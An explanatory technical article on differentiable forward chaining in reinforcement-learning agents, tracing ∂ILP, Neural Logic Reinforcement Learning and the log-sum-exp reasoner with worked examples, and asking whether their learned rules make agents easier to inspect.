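# Differentiable forward chaining in learned agents, and whether its rules make the agents easier to inspect

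## Rules, inference and learned policies: the background

Differentiable forward chaining draws conclusions from if-then rules using smooth arithmetic instead of only true and false. Because the arithmetic is smooth, gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can also adjust the rules. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) used the method to learn logic programs from labelled examples, and other researchers have since built it into agents that learn to act in block worlds, mazes and Atari video games. Such an agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, is a list of weighted rules. For Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example `up(X) :- is_empty(Oxygen)`, with a weight of 0.73, which means "go up if the oxygen is empty". People could check such an agent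 by reading its rules, provided that those rules govern what it does.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. At each time step the agent is in a state and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The agent is trained to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value function estimates the expected return from a given state.

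Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the family of training methods that matters most here, the policy-gradient methods. They run the agent, record what it did and what it earned, and then shift the policy's parameters θ. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the simplest version of the update is

θ ← θ + η · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, η is a small step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Actions that preceded a high return become more probable. Because Gₜ varies a great deal from one run to the next, many methods compare it with the estimate of a learned value function. The policy is then the actor and the value function the critic. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard algorithm of this actor-critic type. Once training ends, only the actor chooses actions, so the critic can stay an unreadable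 neural network without making the finished agent any harder to inspect.

The actor is hard to inspect because it is usually a neural network too, a long chain of multiplications and additions over numbers set by training, and no single number need correspond to a condition such as "an enemy is near". Work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, shows what reading such a network involves. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to look for planning concepts in the network's internal activity, then altered that activity to confirm that the plans they had found affected the agent's moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined each channel in a network of the same design. They could label 75 of its 96 channels and found no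 pattern in the other 21. Of the labelled channels, 59 hold the future path of a box or of the player. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the network's other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

Their interpretation was good enough to guide changes to the network. By strengthening the connections that extend a path, they got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. So neural policies can in principle be inspected. But it took a research project to partly describe one network for one puzzle, and in the meantime an agent can rely on cues that nobody has noticed.

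### Atoms, rules and forward chaining

Rule-based agents build on logic programming, an older formalism. An atom is a predicate applied to objects, such as closeby(player, enemy). It may contain variables, which by convention begin with a capital letter, as in closeby(X, Y). An atom with no variables is called ground. A rule has the form "head if body", where the head is one atom and the body is a list of atoms that must all hold. A rule with an empty body states a fact. Replacing every variable in a rule with an object gives a ground instance of the rule.

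Two rules are enough to define which cells of a maze an agent can get to from which others:

```
reachable(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
reachable(X,Y) :- edge(X,Z), reachable(Z,Y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". One cell is reachable from a second if a passage joins them directly, or if a passage leads from the second to a third cell from which the first is reachable. With four cells a, b, c and d, the rule with two variables has 16 ground instances and the rule with three has 64.

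Forward chaining applies all of these instances to what is already known, adds the conclusions, and repeats. If F is the set of ground atoms established so far, one round replaces F by

cn(F) = F ∪ { h : some ground instance "h if b₁, …, bₘ" has every bᵢ in F }

This function cn, the consequence operator, keeps every old fact and adds the head of every rule whose whole body already holds. Suppose the four cells lie in a row, with one-way passages from a to b, from b to c and from c to d. The rounds then go as follows.

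| Round | Facts added | Facts held in total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | edge(a,b), edge(b,c), edge(c,d) | 3 |
| 1 | reachable(a,b), reachable(b,c), reachable(c,d) | 6 |
| 2 | reachable(a,c), reachable(b,d) | 8 |
| 3 | reachable(a,d) | 9 |
| 4 | none | 9 |

The fact reachable(a,d) cannot be derived until the third round because the body of its rule needs reachable(b,d), which is only derived in the second. A reasoner limited to two rounds would never derive it, however good its rules were. The action rules that Shindo and colleagues print need only one round to derive every action they support, because each has an action as its head and only observations in its body.

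### Why the process stops, and where

The set in the last row is a fixed point, meaning that applying cn to it gives back the same set. The process always reaches a fixed point when the set of rules is finite and has no function symbols (which can build new objects from old ones without end), because there are finitely many ground atoms, here 32, and every round before the last adds at least one. This holds even if the maze has loops. Evans and Grefenstette apply the same two rules, with "connected" for "reachable", to three nodes joined in a circle, and the process halts once it has all nine pairs because going round again adds nothing new. Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, a survey of the rule language with this restriction, add that the running time is polynomial in the size of the input if the number of arguments per predicate has a fixed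 limit.

The fixed point that forward chaining reaches is also the smallest one. Write the given facts as rules with empty bodies, so that the process can start from the empty set. The operator is monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Now take any fixed point M. The empty set lies inside M, and if F lies inside M then cn(F) lies inside cn(M), which is M. Every round therefore stays within M, and so does the result. (Monotonicity would fail if bodies could contain "not", because a new fact could then cancel an old conclusion.)

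Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski proved in 1976 that this least fixed point contains exactly the ground atoms that the rules entail. A program entails an atom if the atom is true in every model, that is, in every possible situation in which all the facts and rules hold. Forward chaining derives only entailed atoms, because it adds a head only when the body holds, and any model must then contain that head too. It also derives every entailed atom. The least fixed point is itself a model, since no rule has a true body and a missing head, so any atom outside it is false in at least one model and is not entailed. In the row of cells, reachable(d,a) is such an atom. Van Emden and Kowalski's own operator rederives the old facts at each step instead of keeping them, but Ceri and colleagues note that it has the same least fixed point.

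This is a strong guarantee for inspection. Someone who knows the facts and rules of a crisp program (one with no weights and only true-or-false atoms) can work out all its conclusions with pencil and paper, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

### What gradient descent needs

Policy-gradient training can work even if the game or the reward changes abruptly, because the update doesn't differentiate either of them. It does differentiate log π(a|s), so the policy's action probabilities must vary smoothly with its parameters.

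A crisp program fails this condition. Suppose a parameter w decides whether the second reachability rule belongs to the program, and the rule counts as present when w is above 0.5. Moving w from 0.6 to 0.7 changes no conclusion, so the slope is zero and gives gradient descent no direction in which to move w. At 0.5 the conclusions change abruptly, so the slope is undefined. *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (2023) describes the same obstacle in networks with hard thresholds. A crisp policy also gives probability zero to any action it excludes, so the agent never tries the action and never learns what reward it would have brought.

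One remedy keeps the threshold but substitutes an artificial gradient. The straight-through estimator, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in a 2012 lecture, applies the threshold when computing the output but computes the gradient as if the threshold had passed its input through unchanged. The method is still in use. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) trains on-off gates with a variant of it so that the network keeps its hard decisions. An early written account, *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), calls the estimator clearly biased. The estimated gradient has the correct sign with a single layer, but this is not guaranteed with several layers, and forward chaining over several rounds is a computation with several layers.

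Differentiable forward chaining instead makes the computation smooth by replacing four parts of crisp inference. The set of true facts becomes a valuation, a vector that gives every ground atom a degree of truth, normally between 0 and 1. A predicate function supplies the starting values. For is_empty(Oxygen), Shindo and colleagues suggest a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns an oxygen reading between 0 and 100 into a score between 0 and 1. "And" can become multiplication, which agrees with the logical version whenever all the values are 0 or 1. "Or", which applies when several ground instances support the same head, becomes a smooth approximation of the maximum.

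The remaining part is choosing the rules. Evans and Grefenstette generate many candidate rules from a template and give each one a flag that turns it on or off. Learning then means finding flags for which the active rules entail the positive examples and none of the negative ones. They make this on-off search continuous, so gradient descent can move gradually towards some rules and away from others. Later agents attach learned weights to their rules for the same purpose.

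Suppose a vision system is only fairly sure of each passage in the row of cells and gives each edge atom the value 0.9. With multiplication for "and", reachable(c,d) gets 0.9, reachable(b,d) gets 0.81 and reachable(a,d) gets 0.729. A small increase in edge(a,b) now raises reachable(a,d) by 0.81 times as much, which gives training a slope to use. But multiplication also lowers the value with each added passage. Over seven passages it drops to 0.48, below one half, whereas a reasoner that uses only true and false and accepts all seven passages would derive that the last cell is reachable, with no loss of certainty.

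### Four tests of inspectability

Evans and Grefenstette concede that a large learned program with many invented predicates becomes less readable, but argue that it is still easier to understand than a large array of numbers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) splits interpretability into several ideas and argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. For an agent that acts on rules, researchers can test four narrower questions: whether a person can read the policy, predict its actions, find and repair a fault in it, and trust that the rules shown are the ones the agent follows.

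How easy a policy is to read depends on its length and on whether the reader can look up what each symbol means. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code so that the comparison is fair, then use its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They separately measure how long the policy takes to compute one action, as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision. The two measures can differ, because a large decision tree takes long to read but uses only one branch for each decision. No type of policy they tried gave the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task. They tested linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks, so the result does not carry over directly to weighted logic rules.

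Predicting what an agent will do takes more than reading its rules. In the rules that Shindo and colleagues print for Kangaroo, a game of platforms and ladders, the weights for going up, right and left are 0.73, 0.74 and 0.72. The three rules are easy to understand, but when the conditions of two of them are partly met, weights this close hardly separate the actions. The choice then depends on the exact output of predicate functions that do not appear in the list. The direct test is to show people a state and ask them what the agent will do.

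Repair matters because reinforcement-learning agents often behave unexpectedly where rewards are rare or safety is at stake (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025, *STACHE*). Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The data supported this, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that protected them. A score on past data cannot expose a fault like this, but a person who sees the pattern written out may notice it. An agent passes the test if someone can find the faulty rule, change it, and get the intended change in behaviour without causing new faults elsewhere.

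Readable rules are of little use for inspecting an agent if something else picks its actions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a model interpretable by design gives explanations faithful to what it computes, whereas a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. The fidelity of the rules shown to a reader is the degree to which they determine the agent's actions. It can fall if a neural network shares in the decision, or if the printed rules leave out weights that affect which action is chosen. One check is to run the printed rules on their own and count how often they pick the agent's action. A high count does not prove fidelity, since two models can agree on nearly every case for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.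 Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that relied on race, and inferred that COMPAS did too, but COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

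## ∂ILP and Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning: a differentiable rule learner and the first policy built on it

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns logic programs from examples. Some earlier differentiable systems learned only single rules. ∂ILP, which Evans and Grefenstette built at DeepMind, uses labelled examples to learn several rules together, including recursive ones, in which a predicate appears in its own definition. Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning, from the University of Liverpool, later replaced the labels with reward to train a policy.

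### Candidate rules

The row of four cells, with passages from a to b, b to c and c to d, is a convenient example because Evans and Grefenstette work through the same problem using different names. The three edge atoms are the background facts. Six reachable atoms, from reachable(a,b) to reachable(c,d), are positive examples, and the other ten are negative. The task is to find the two rules that define reachability.

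A person first supplies a template for each rule. The template sets how many variables the body may contain beyond those in the head, and whether the body may use predicates that are themselves defined by rules, such as reachable, or only given ones, such as edge. Every rule has exactly two atoms in its body (the same atom twice, if one is enough), uses predicates with at most two arguments, and does not include names of particular objects. The program then generates every rule that fits and drops duplicates, rules whose head reappears in the body, and rules with a head variable that the body lacks. This leaves 8 candidates for the first reachability rule, which may use only edge and no extra variable, and 58 for the recursive rule, which has one extra variable.

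Each predicate also gets exactly two rules. Neither this limit nor the limit of two atoms per body reduces what the programs can express, because a longer definition can use extra predicates, called invented predicates, as intermediate steps. The template fixes the number of invented predicates and how many arguments each takes, but training determines their meaning, and they have placeholder names such as pred1.

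### One inference step

∂ILP attaches a trainable number W[j,k] to each way of pairing a first rule j with a second rule k, which makes 8 × 58 = 464 numbers in the example. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to 1:

w[j,k] = exp(W[j,k]) / Σ exp(W[j′,k′])

where the sum runs over all pairs. Evans and Grefenstette first tried the cheaper alternative of one weight per rule, which would need only 66 numbers here. On harder tasks that version got stuck in poor solutions, because the two rules for a predicate overwrote each other's conclusions.

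An inference step starts with the separate candidates. For each rule and each possible conclusion, ∂ILP finds the ground instances with that conclusion, multiplies the values of the two body atoms in each, and keeps the largest product. For each pair of rules it keeps the larger of the two results. It then averages over all 464 pairs, using the weights w, and merges this average y with the atom's old value x by the probabilistic sum:

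x ⊕ y = x + y − xy

This is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Taking the larger of x and y would also keep the result between 0 and 1, but it passes a gradient only to the larger one. On one task, learning which numbers are even, 100% of runs succeeded with the probabilistic sum and 34% with the maximum.

Suppose that training has so far put a weight of 0.9 on the correct pair of rules. The other 0.1 lies on a pair whose rules both require edge(X,X), a passage from a cell to itself. The row has no such passage, so that pair derives nothing. Three steps then give these values:

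| Atom | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reachable(a,b) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| reachable(a,c) | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.979 |
| reachable(a,d) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| reachable(d,a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In step 1, the non-recursive rule gives reachable(a,b) the value 1, which the weight reduces to 0.9. In step 2, the recursive rule derives reachable(a,c) by multiplying edge(a,b), which is 1, by reachable(b,c), now 0.9, and the weight reduces the product to 0.81. Step 3 uses reachable(b,d) in the same way to give reachable(a,d) the value 0.729. The atoms appear in the same order as in crisp forward chaining, so the template must allow at least T = 3 steps.

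The value of reachable(a,b) rises from 0.9 to 0.999 without any new evidence. Each step derives the atom again from the same passage, and the probabilistic sum counts the repeat as independent support. The final value therefore depends on how many steps the program runs, so it isn't a reliable measure of confidence in the conclusion.

Training compares each atom's final value p with its label. The loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. Here reachable(a,d) contributes 0.316 and reachable(a,b) only 0.001, so the longest derivation has the most influence on the next update. The value of reachable(a,d) is w³, where w is the weight on the correct pair, and raising w from 0.90 to 0.91 increases that value by about 0.025. As w approaches 1, the valuation approaches the output of the crisp program. Training changes only the weights. Afterwards, Evans and Grefenstette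 print every rule with a probability above 0.1, a threshold they chose arbitrarily.

### What ∂ILP could learn

They tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. Each run started from random weights, trained for 6,000 steps and succeeded if it then gave the right answers for background facts it had not seen. With 200 runs per task, every run succeeded on 11 tasks. Among the other nine, 70% of runs learned the uncle relation, 48.5% learned even numbers using an invented "plus two" predicate, and 10% learned which numbers are divisible by three. Low success rates are mostly an inconvenience, since one can train many times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. The rules cannot mention particular numbers, so a program that fits the examples has little room to memorize them. The divisibility program, for example, was learned from the numbers 0 to 6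 and holds for integers of any size.

Metagol, a leading symbolic rule learner of the time, solved 17 of the 20 tasks and fell into infinite loops on the other three. It could also solve problems that were too large for ∂ILP, so these results do not show that ∂ILP was the stronger learner overall. ∂ILP's clearer advantage was its tolerance of wrong labels. A conventional ILP system looks for a program that fits every label, so a single wrong label can rule out the intended program. Evans and Grefenstette flipped a fixed share of the labels in six tasks and measured the squared error on test data. With 10% of labels wrong, the mean error was 0.000 on four tasks, 0.005 on graph connectedness and 0.065 on the son relation. With 20% wrong, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171 across the six tasks.

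They also measured how clear-cut the learned program was by recording how evenly the probability was spread over the candidate rules. On some tasks the program became more clear-cut again as the share of wrong labels approached 100%. If every label for "even" is switched, ∂ILP learns a definite rule for odd numbers, so a rule with a weight near 1 is not evidence that the training signal was right.

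For images, they connected ∂ILP to a neural network already trained to recognize handwritten digits. The network's output for a picture became the starting values of atoms such as image(2), which might get 0.8 if the digit looked mostly like a 2. From pairs of pictures, each with one yes-or-no label, ∂ILP learned to tell whether the left number was smaller than the right. It still did so reliably when training left out 70% of the possible pairs of numbers, whereas a plain neural network got steadily worse as more pairs were missing. The plain network could not infer that 2 is less than 4 from examples showing that 2 is less than 3 and 3 is less than 4.

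The cost is memory. ∂ILP stores intermediate values for every pair of candidate rules and every ground atom, and Evans and Grefenstette estimate the total as

(2nT + 3n|C|) · (number of rule pairs)

where n is the number of ground atoms and |C| the number of objects. The four-cell example has n = 33 (one atom is a dummy that is always false) and needs about 276,000 stored numbers. With 40 cells n is 3,201, and the same two rules need about 187 million. Ten times as many objects take almost 700 times the memory. This is why ∂ILP allows no predicates with three arguments, and why its authors left the larger standard datasets alone.

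Templates are the other limitation, and Evans and Grefenstette call them the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own. A template that is too narrow excludes the right program, and one that is too wide exhausts memory. They avoided writing templates by hand only by trying one after another on a large cluster of machines. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) replace templates with attention, a learned weighting over the available inputs, and report that their system recovers correct rules from partly mislabelled data more reliably than earlier differentiable learners.

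### Turning the program into a policy

Reinforcement learning has no labels for the correct action, so Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, kept ∂ILP's differentiable inference but changed its input and output stages. A state encoder turns the current state into atoms, the rules derive values for a set of action atoms, and an action decoder turns those values into probabilities. They wrote the encoder and decoder by hand.

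In their block world, four blocks stand on a floor. The encoder supplies on(X,Y), meaning that block X rests on Y, and top(X), meaning that X is the top block of its column. One background fact identifies the floor. The actions are the 25 atoms move(X,Y), where X and Y can each be any of the four blocks or the floor. An impossible move leaves the blocks where they are.

They also reduced the computing resources needed for inference by returning to one weight per candidate rule. When several rules support the same atom, the probabilistic sum combines them, so they no longer overwrite one another. After each step the program adds only the initial facts, not the whole previous valuation, so repeating a derivation no longer inflates its value. All their experiments fitted into 10 GB of memory.

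Let v(a) be the final value of the atom for action a, σ the sum of these values over all actions, and |A| the number of actions. The policy is

π(a|s) = v(a) / σ, if σ ≥ 1

π(a|s) = v(a) + (1 − σ) / |A|, if σ < 1

The second line ties a rule's influence on the agent to its weight. Suppose the rules support one of the 25 moves with a value of 0.1 and no other move. Dividing by the sum would give that move a probability of 1, so a rule with a negligible weight could control the agent completely. Under the formula the move gets 0.136, and the agent can act reliably only if the rule's weight rises towards 1. Jiang and Luo report that simple division led to "tricky policies", and that their version was crucial for getting rules that people could interpret and that worked in new situations.

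Every operation from the rule weights to π(a|s) is differentiable, so the ordinary policy-gradient update can train the weights. The gradient passes back through the decoder and the inference steps to the weights of the rules that supported the chosen action. The critic used during training is a small neural network.

### Returns in training and after changes

The agent learned three block tasks: stacking scattered blocks into one column, spreading a column out on the floor, and putting one particular block on another. It received a reward of 1 for finishing and a penalty of 0.02 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. In a fourth task, cliff-walking, it had to cross a 5 × 5 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right without stepping on the cliff between them. Stepping on the cliff brought a penalty of 1. In a windy version, the agent moved downwards 10% of the time, whatever action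 it chose.

Jiang and Luo compared the rules with a neural network that had two hidden layers, then tested both without retraining after changing the starting position or the size of the problem. The table gives some of the average returns over 500 episodes. In the block tasks, an agent that never finishes gets a return of −0.98.

| Task | Condition | Rules | Neural network | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
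| Unstack | training | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Unstack | 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack | training | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Stack | two blocks swapped | 0.913 | −0.980 | 0.940 |
| Stack | 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Block on block | training | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Block on block | 7 blocks | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff | training | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Cliff | start at top right | 0.809 | −0.980 | 0.920 |
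| Cliff | 7 × 7 grid | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |
| Windy cliff | training | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Windy cliff | start at top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Windy cliff | 6 × 6 grid | 0.345 | −1.110 | 0.748 |

The network was slightly better at four of the five training tasks but failed after most changes to them. Even swapping two blocks made it fail, partly because its input recorded which block stood at which position, so a swap produced a pattern that was not in its training data. The rules cannot refer to a particular block, so a swap does not affect them. Jiang and Luo cite relational neural networks that transfer to new situations much better than plain ones, so the comparison shows the benefit of reasoning about relations more than that of logic itself.

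In the windy task, the network did better than the rules from all three new starting positions, possibly because the wind had pushed it over more of the grid during training. It still failed on larger grids, where the rules also lost much of their advantage over a bad policy, scoring 0.345, less than half of the optimum.

### Reading a learned policy

The learned program for stacking has four invented predicates. The number before each rule is its weight.

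```
0.964  pred1(X,Y) :- on(X,Z), top(Y).
0.970  pred2(X)   :- on(X,Y), isFloor(Y).
0.923  pred4(X,Y) :- pred2(X), pred1(Y,X).
0.960  pred3(X)   :- on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X).
0.903  move(X,Y)  :- pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y).
```

Deriving a move takes at least three inference steps: one for pred1 and pred2, one for pred3 and pred4, and one for the move itself. A reader has to interpret the rules in the same order. The atom pred2(X) holds if X stands on the floor, and pred3(X) holds if X is the top block of a column at least two blocks high. The atom pred4(X,Y) holds if X stands on the floor with nothing on it, and Y can be any block. The last rule then means "move a single block from the floor to the top of a column that has at least two blocks". Jiang and Luo give the same reading, but they found no meaningful interpretation for pred1(X,Y), which holds if X is any block and Y is the top of any column.

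Deciphering the program exposes a fault that would be hard to guess from the returns alone. The task starts with all four blocks on the floor. No rule applies because no column is two blocks high, so the agent moves at random until it happens to put one block on another, which 12 of the 25 actions do.

The weights also affect the agent's behavior. When one block is left over, the rules support only one move. Its value is the product of the weights along its derivation, 0.903 × 0.960 × 0.964 × 0.923 × 0.970 × 0.964 = 0.72, and the decoder turns this into a probability of 0.73. The agent therefore does something else about one time in four, usually an impossible move that changes nothing, although someone who read the five rules as plain true-or-false statements would expect it to make the supported move every time. With both effects included, the printed program should take about 4.6 moves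 on average when 3 would be enough, for a return of 0.91, and Jiang and Luo measured 0.910.

The same calculation works less well for a start with two columns of two blocks. Again no rule applies, because no block stands alone on the floor, and the predicted return is about 0.84. The measured one was 0.897. Candidate rules with weights too small to print could explain the difference, since with 25 equally likely actions even a slight preference changes the odds. (The published optimum for this start is 0.94, which corresponds to three moves, although two are enough. The start that was tested may therefore differ from the one described.)

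The cliff-walking program has one invented predicate. current(X,Y) gives the agent's column X and row Y, counted from 0 at the bottom left, and succ(X,Y) means Y is the number after X.

```
0.990  right()  :- current(X,Y), succ(Z,Y).
0.561  down()   :- pred(X), last(X).
0.411  down()   :- current(X,Y), last(X).
0.988  pred(X)  :- zero(Y), current(X,Z).
0.653  left()   :- current(X,Y), succ(X,X).
0.982  up()     :- current(X,Y), zero(Y).
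```

The agent goes up from the bottom row, right from any other row, and down at the right-hand edge. These rules never make it go left, because the rule for left requires a number to be its own successor. At the right-hand edge, the rules for right and down both apply with similar values, so the agent walks into the wall about half the time. From the top right corner, it therefore takes roughly twice the four moves needed, which would lower the return from 0.92 to about 0.84. This accounts for most of the drop to 0.809.

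The agent learned two rules for going down, weighted 0.561 and 0.411, that have the same meaning. Some number is always zero, so pred(X) holds exactly when X is the agent's column. A reader who looked only at the weights could easily think the agent was undecided between two different conditions.

### Do unnamed predicates defeat the purpose?

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested how well people understand logic programs. They gave 78 students with some training in the logic programming language Prolog four programs that defined family relations such as grandparent. Every program used the name p for the relation it defined. In the rule bodies, some students saw the names father and mother, while others saw q1 and q2. Some versions also used an additional unnamed predicate that meant "parent". The students then answered seven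 questions about each program.

Average scores were higher with the meaningful names in all four programs, though the effect was statistically significant in only one. Students who could say what p meant also did better. For the ancestor relation, those who named it correctly got 5.75 answers right on average, against 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. This does not prove that a name helps, because able students may be better at both naming the relation and answering the questions, and asking students to think of a name before the questions brought no general improvement. The unnamed "parent" predicate brought no general improvement either. It had a marginally significant benefit only for great-grandparent, where it reduces eight rules to three, and only among students who saw no meaningful names and had to suggest one after the questions.

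Expert readers can understand a program from its structure alone. In a pilot with 16 computer science students who knew Prolog and logic well, 13 answered everything correctly, and most could name the relations whether or not the programs contained meaningful names.

The stacking policy supports them. Its invented predicates exist because a body can hold only two atoms, and a reader can remove them by substituting their definitions:

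```
move(X,Y) :- on(X,F), isFloor(F), top(X), top(Y), on(Y,Z), on(Z,W).
```

This single rule covers the same moves as the original five and uses only predicates that Jiang and Luo named, so the reader doesn't have to guess what pred1 means. The substitution is mechanical and works for any program without recursion, although the result can be longer than the original, as with the eight rules for great-grandparent.

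Readers have to understand a recursive predicate as it stands, because without recursion a relation such as reachability would need a separate rule for every possible path length. Only 32 of the 78 students correctly named the ancestor program, which has the same form as reachability, though it came last, when they may have been tired. The students had known the ancestor relation since childhood, whereas an invented predicate in an agent's policy may not correspond to any concept its reader has.

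∂ILP's programs for comparing two pictured numbers show how much a learned program's readability depends on luck. In one solution, the invented predicate is the less-than relation, and a reader can rename it accordingly. In another, it holds for pairs of neighbouring numbers from the left-hand number upwards, and the program checks whether the right-hand number appears in one of those pairs. Both programs solve the task, and the training objective doesn't favour the one that is easier to read.

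Predicates with ordinary names can mislead as well. In another experiment, Evans and Grefenstette let training decide which digit atom each picture activated. To learn the predecessor relation, the system assigned a picture of the number n to the atom for 9 − n, which let it use the successor relation directly. A reader who saw that the atom for 1 was true would conclude that the picture showed a 1, when it showed an 8.

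## The log-sum-exp reasoner: how closely soft inference tracks entailment

∂ILP allows only two atoms in a rule body, and Jiang and Luo's agent kept that limit. Most later agents use a reasoner from the Technical University of Darmstadt that accepts longer bodies. Shindo, Dhami and Kersting built it to classify images using rules that a person supplies (*Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, 2021). αILP, a later system from the same group, added a search for the rules. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues put the reasoner into NUDGE, an agent that plays small games (*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, 2023). Ye, Chau and colleagues use it in H2RL, an agent that needs its rules only during training (*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, 2026).

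Ye and colleagues describe the repeated inference step as an approximation of logical entailment. The approximation is close only if a smoothing parameter, γ, is small and training has settled firmly on particular rules.

### One inference step

Delfosse and colleagues explain the method with two objects and one rule:

```
jump(agent) :- type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy), closeby(O1,O2).
```

The rule that the agent should jump if it is close to an enemy has two ground instances, because the variables O1 and O2 can stand for the two objects in either order. Before inference, the program finds all such instances and stores them in a table called the index tensor. The entry I[i,j,k,l] is the position in the valuation v of the l-th body atom that rule i needs to derive atom j through its k-th ground instance. Rules differ in length, so the program pads short bodies with an atom that is always true.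 Where a rule cannot derive an atom, the program enters an atom that is always false.

An inference step then consists of five operations:

b[i,j,k] = product over l of v[I[i,j,k,l]]

c[i,j] = softor over k of b[i,j,k]

h[j,m] = Σᵢ w[m,i] · c[i,j]

r[j] = softor over m of h[j,m]

new v[j] = softor(r[j], v[j])

The first line computes "and" by multiplying the values of the body atoms. The second combines the ground instances of a rule, any of which is enough to support the conclusion. The third and fourth lines choose the rules. The policy has M slots, and each slot m uses a softmax to spread a total weight of 1 over all the candidate rules, so training can gradually move each slot towards one rule. In the game GetOut, where the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, NUDGE has five slots and ten candidate rules. The last line merges the new conclusions with the old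 valuation, and the program repeats the whole step T times.

The soft-or function is a scaled version of a standard formula called log-sum-exp:

softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ ln( exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ) )

Suppose the three body atoms of the jump rule have the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which Delfosse and colleagues use to illustrate a valuation, and the other ground instance has the value 0. The product of the three values is 0.144. NUDGE's trained policy for GetOut gives the jump rule a weight of 0.574, which reduces the product to 0.083. With γ = 0.01, the final value is about 0.086, because soft-or assigns slightly more than zero even to rules that cannot derive a jump.

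The index tensor has one entry for every combination of rule, ground atom, ground instance and body position. Its size therefore grows quickly with the number of objects. In the image tasks of Shindo and colleagues, one rule requires five objects to lie on a line. With nine objects to choose from, that rule has 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 ground instances for a single conclusion. (BlendRL saves memory by reasoning over a graph instead.)

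### False atoms rise above zero

Let m be the largest of the n inputs to soft-or. The sum inside the logarithm is at least exp(m/γ), because that is one of its terms, and at most n·exp(m/γ), because no term is larger. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by γ gives

m ≤ softor(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ m + γ ln n

The result is close to the maximum when one input is much larger than the rest. *What Is the Log-Sum-Exp Function?* (Higham, 2021) gives examples with γ = 1. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 give 3.41, whereas 1, 2 and 30 give a result that exceeds 30 by less than a trillionth. The result reaches the upper limit when all the inputs are equal. This is common in logical inference because most ground instances of most rules are false, and soft-or turns n zeros into γ ln n.

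These small errors add up during an inference step. Suppose an atom starts at 0 and all the bodies that could support it stay at 0. Combining S ground instances gives γ ln S for each rule. The weighted average over rules leaves this unchanged, since the weights in a slot sum to 1, and combining M slots gives γ ln(SM). Merging with the old value of 0 gives γ ln(SM + 1), and each further step adds another SM inside the logarithm. After T steps the atom has the value

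γ ln(TSM + 1)

even though nothing supports it.

Some bodies rise above 0 because the published equations update every atom, including the observations. An observation that starts false has the value γ ln(SM + 1) after one step. In the second step, a body with one false atom and two true ones also has this value, whereas crisp logic would give it 0. If every ground instance has exactly one false atom in its body, the conclusion reaches 2γ ln(SM + 1) after two steps. The table gives the values for five slots and three objects, with S = 6 because a rule with two object variables can combine three objects in six ways.

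| Value of a false conclusion | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.034 | 0.343 |
| After two steps, if all bodies stay at 0 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| After two steps, if each body is one atom short | 0.069 | 0.687 |

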